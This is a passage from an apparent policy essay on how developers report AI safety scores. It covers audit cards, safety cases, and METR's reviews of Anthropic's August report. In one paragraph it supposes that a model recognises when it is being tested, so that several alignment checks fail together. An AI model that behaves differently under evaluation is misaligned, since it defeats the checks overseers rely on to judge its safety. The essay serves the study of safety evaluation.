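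Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low score came from two days of testing or two months. Such a disclosure can be short. In the opening lines of METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues state that they relied only on Anthropic's report, that the review was relatively lightweight and that Anthropic could have vetoed it. Readers then know not to treat METR's agreement as the result of a full investigation.

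An audit card can't make an evaluator independent or a test realistic, and it relies on evaluators to describe themselves honestly. But it takes little effort to complete, and few of the facts it includes would help an attacker or a competitor.

### Scores inside a written argument

A more demanding proposal would have developers publish a safety score only as part of a written argument for why the system is safe, often called a safety case. Developers would state what the score is meant to show and what else must be true for the system to be safe.

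Anthropic's August report comes close to this format. Its case on misalignment has eight main claims, including that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without the company noticing. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Separate claims cover whether safeguards would limit the harm if the company was wrong. A reader can see that the alignment scores support one part of one claim, and can ask how much of the case would remain without them.

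The format can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a developer has three checks that would each miss a dangerous tendency 30% of the time. If the checks fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, the chance is still 30%. A developer who lists three checks without discussing how they might fail together can make the risk look about a tenth of its real size.

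Many of the August report's conclusions also use vague terms such as "somewhat unlikely", which no single result could refute. METR's May review showed that an argument can fail to support a conclusion that is probably correct. Readers who judged Opus 4.6 only by the quality of Anthropic's reasoning would have been more worried than METR thought necessary.

Requiring an argument is sensible when a developer uses a score to claim that a system is safe. But if developers were forbidden to publish scores without one, they would have an excuse to withhold results they found awkward to explain, and outsiders would lose figures for testing the argument. METR could correct Anthropic's reasoning in May because it had test results from outside Anthropic's report. Developers should therefore publish scores and test conditions even before they have an argument, but should not call a system safe until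 they have one.
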